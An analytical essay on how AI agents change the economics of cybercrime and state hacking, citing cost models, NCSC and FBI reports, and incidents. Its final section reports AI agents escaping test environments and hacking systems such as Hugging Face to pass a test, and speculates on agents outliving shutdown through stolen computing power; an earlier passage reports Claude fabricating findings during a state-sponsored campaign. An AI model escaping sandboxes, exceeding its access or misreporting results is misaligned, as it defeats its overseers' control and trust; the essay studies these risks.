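Carlini and colleagues expect AI to raise what each victim is worth to an attacker. A ransomware gang makes the same demand of everyone because it can't afford to read each victim's files. A model can read them and work out what the victim would pay most to protect. In their tests, cheap models searched half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron for $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. A conventional scanning tool searched them for $1.50 but found only half as many passwords. Reading stolen files is therefore already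 cheap compared with stealing them, though someone still has to collect the money.

### Firms that relied on being ignored

Murphy and Stone call firms with old software, few security staff and slow repairs "trailing-edge organizations." They cite British government figures to show how common such firms are. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a proof of identity in addition to the password), and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the past year.

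Neglect on this scale may have been rational. If a firm thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $100,000, it shouldn't pay more than $1,000 a year even for perfect protection. If agents raise the chance to 10 percent, it should be willing to pay up to $10,000. But the firm can't see that its odds have changed, and Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to raise their spending sharply only after a successful attack.

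A 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. When spending is low, the defender has probably missed the flaw that an attacker finds, but a system has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough can find nearly all of them. A large technology company can hope to do this. A firm that takes months to install an update can't achieve the same protection by buying a model, because it already has fixes that it doesn't use.

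A small firm can also be worth more to an attacker than the money in its own accounts. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through neglected devices and niche web services, then move into more sensitive systems connected to them. If one small supplier in 100 gives access to a customer worth $50,000 to the attacker, that adds $500 to the average value of breaking into a supplier. This alone would justify using the table's agent at $200 per success.

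### Why most easy attacks never happen

There is a good argument that all this exaggerates the danger. People had terrible passwords long before AI agents existed, and most of them came to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by pointing out that an attack has to pay on average. If an attacker tries *N* people, the expected profit is

(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*),

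where *p* is each person's chance of falling for the attack, *G* is what the attacker would gain from that person, and *s* is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud. The attacker pays for every failure, so a crowd of careful people protects the careless ones among them.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1 percent of people do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. The attack then works on one person in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they get into the same accounts and have to share what is there, so each one's average return per person tried is a hundred-millionth of the account's value. Florêncio and Herley conclude that everyone can be sloppy, provided that they are sloppy in different ways.

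Finding profitable victims is also hard. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to pay off when only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. That attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Doctors reading mammograms, with decades of data to draw on, achieve a ratio of about 14.5.

A thief also has to get the money out. American banks must refund most victims of online fraud, and they can reverse a fraudulent transfer. The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* gives the example of a $100 theft in which the mule keeps $10 and forwards $90. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $100 back from the mule, who therefore loses the $90 that the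 thief gained.

Money mules don't last long and are hard to recruit, which would explain why stolen bank passwords have sold for a small fraction of the money in the accounts. This scarcity also fits criminals' choice of targets. In 2007 the four largest American financial firms managed more than $4 trillion but attracted less than 1 percent of phishing. PayPal handled $12 billion in payments and attracted 40 percent of phishing sites, probably because it was built for sending money to strangers.

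Threatpost's *Money Mules, Not Customers, The Real Victims of Bank Fraud* quotes the two researchers describing "a large lake of credentials" that drains through "a narrow pipe of mules". Reducing the number of credentials stolen might not reduce the harm at all. By the same logic, agents that steal ten times as many passwords might not increase it.

### How much of that protection survives

Making different security mistakes protects firms from a program that tries one trick on everyone, but protects them much less from an agent that tries whatever seems promising. Suppose there are 50 weaknesses, each present at one firm in 500. A program that tests for one of them gets into 0.2 percent of firms. An agent that could recognise and use all 50 would get into almost 10 percent, the share with at least one weakness. That is close to the success rate in the campaign against online shops, though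 the match may be a coincidence.

Cheap attempts also make it less important to choose victims well. Suppose one firm in 1,000 is a profitable target, worth $2,000 to the attacker. If a human attempt costs $240, 12 percent of attempts must succeed to break even, so the attacker has to select firms by a trait that is 120 times as common among profitable targets as among firms overall. At $4 an attempt, 0.2 percent is enough, and the trait needs to be only twice as common, so selecting firms that run an online shop might be enough.

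AI will probably make it more common for several attackers to break into the same firm. Many criminals use the same few models and the same free software, so their agents are likely to find the same weaknesses in the same firms. If ten gangs break into a firm that would have yielded $1,000, they average $100 each, which is less than the $200 each successful break-in costs, so the firm is no longer worth attacking. Competition could protect some small firms in this way, although ten break-ins may well do a firm more damage than one.

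The shortage of ways to cash out is the most serious objection, but how much it matters depends on what is scarce. Suppose a gang has enough negotiators to extort ten victims a month, and one victim in 50 would pay $100,000 while the others would pay $1,000. If the gang breaks into 50 firms, it finds one high-paying victim and earns $109,000 from its best ten. If it breaks into 500, it finds ten high-paying victims and earns $1 million. At $50 per breach, the extra 450 break-ins cost $22,500. Cheap break-ins can therefore raise the gang's income about ninefold without more negotiators, if it can tell which victims would pay the most. The agents used by the man in Addis Ababa were already ranking his victims by projected value.

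Breaking into more bank accounts doesn't earn thieves more if the limit is how much money their mules can move. Mules who can move $50,000 a month will move $50,000 whether it comes from one account or 50. In ransomware, though, the victim makes the payment, usually in a cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse it. The gang still has to launder the money, but it doesn't need a mule for every theft.

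The objection is therefore strong for theft from private bank accounts, which Florêncio and Herley were writing about. Their model explicitly leaves out companies. The objection is much weaker for extortion of firms, and the criminals who gain most from agents are probably gangs that already know how to get paid but have lacked skilled intruders.

### What officials have reported

Official statements from late 2026 mostly describe more of the same kinds of attack. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not to change their goals. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the November post announcing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, found nothing new in the weaknesses or the tools the agents used. According to Martin, the agency said that agents work faster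 than people, search more exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. It warned that they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

The economic argument predicts this. If weak firms were safe because nobody looked at them, cheaper attackers don't need new methods. The NCSC says good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but that is reassuring only for firms that follow it, and two thirds of British businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks.

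The NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to free attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. Tests by the security firm XBOW support the point about cheap models. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, XBOW's head of AI says that mid-priced models can now outperform the best ones if users spend the savings on longer runs. Half a year earlier, such a model would have lost track of a long task. The improvement helps ordinary criminals most, because they have small budgets and don't much care what else their agents break.

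Access to the best models is probably a bigger obstacle for attackers than price. According to CyberScoop, few people could afford the most ambitious methods. It cites an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group of agents used 27 million tokens to find 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately used 6.5 million to find 21. But even at ten times the $2.30 per million tokens that AISI's GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost, 27 million tokens would cost only about $620.

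Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October would have ended with about 1,600, at least eight times the spring level. Many of the cases probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

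These reports are strong evidence that cheap entry has had some effect, but they don't show how much more money criminals are making. Breach reports count victims that noticed and reported a break-in. That number could jump because one supplier's flaw exposed hundreds of customers, or because agents are easy to notice. The FBI's warning is about targeting, which includes failed attacks.

Attacks, breaches and losses can move in different directions. If criminals make 100 attempts, succeed in 20 and cost each victim $50,000, the total loss is $1 million. If agents then make 1,000 attempts on smaller firms, succeed in 50 and cost each victim $10,000, attacks have risen tenfold and breaches by a factor of 2.5, but total losses have halved, although the smaller firms might find $10,000 harder to bear than the earlier victims found $50,000. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers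 but earned its makers very little.

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* warns that widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses have turned out to be wrong by orders of magnitude. Data on how many firms of each size pay ransoms, and how much they pay, would be more useful. If AI agents are making small firms worth attacking, small firms' share of ransom payments should rise.

The timing of the British statements is another reason for caution. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of vulnerabilities software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the agency announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be true, since agents can get in using stolen passwords and old mistakes, but the evidence may also have taken a few weeks to arrive.

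In its latest warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning came on 1 December, after two models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range. It rests on that evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do, whereas the November statement described what they were already doing.

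### Attackers who don't need to save money

A government that wants the files of one ministry cares less about the cost of each attempt. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to give state attackers little help, because states already had the resources they needed and the models of early 2025 were worse than human experts. The first reason is still partly true, but the second is weaker now that agents have taken over a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in.

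For such an attacker, detectable activity can easily cost more than labour. If an operation relies on an exploit chain worth $5 million, and a clumsy agent raises the chance of exposing it by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is $500,000, a year's pay for one of the Google specialists in the earlier cost estimates. It would make sense for a state to keep its best people and exploits for its most important targets, and use agents where discovery matters less.

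The best-known case looks like that second kind of operation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

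Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* overstates the AI's role when it says the AI "autonomously orchestrated the attack". People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tasks. If that were also its share of the working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But the remaining 10 to 20 percent may include the slowest and most skilled work. Someone also had to check the AI's false claims, so five times as many operations is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

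A state can gain from scale much as a criminal can. Spy agencies have limited staff, so they have ignored people and organisations that weren't worth an expert's time. With AI agents, a minor official or a small supplier may become worth attacking. A state also avoids the criminal's main problem, selling stolen information, because it can use the information itself. It needs people to read what it steals, but models can do much of the reading.

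States have begun to use the same cheap tools as criminals. Artex, the attack program that the NCSC saw most often in November, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Martin writes that the FBI has warned of its use by both criminals and state-sponsored groups. A common tool may help to hide who is using it, which could explain why a spy would choose noisy software. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators have often identified attackers by human habits, such as the malicious software they reuse or the way they design exploits. Those habits are harder to see when many operators run the same program.

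### Agents that nobody sent

No criminal or spy directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that models at Anthropic, Meta and other companies have also escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. Most of the economic limits on attackers don't apply to agents like these. They don't have to make a profit, so it doesn't matter whether a victim is rich or whether anyone can cash out. Somebody else pays for their tokens, and the threat of arrest has no obvious effect on them.

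These agents also choose different victims from criminals. They attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it could help them pass a test, not because it was weakly defended or had money. If such incidents continue, the organisations most at risk will be those that hold something agents can use in the tasks companies give them, such as code, data, passwords or computing power. A firm can't judge that risk by estimating what a criminal would earn from attacking it.

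The technical limits on AI agents still apply. Defenders can lock the agents out, some steps can't start until others finish, and agents can misjudge whether they have succeeded. Most importantly, they run on hardware that its owner can switch off.

To keep going after that, agents would need their own computing power. If they had to buy it, they would face the same difficulty as any thief in turning a break-in into money. But they could use stolen computing power directly, without a money mule or a buyer. Whether they could keep going on stolen computing power alone depends on whether each captured machine lasts long enough to capture at least one more.
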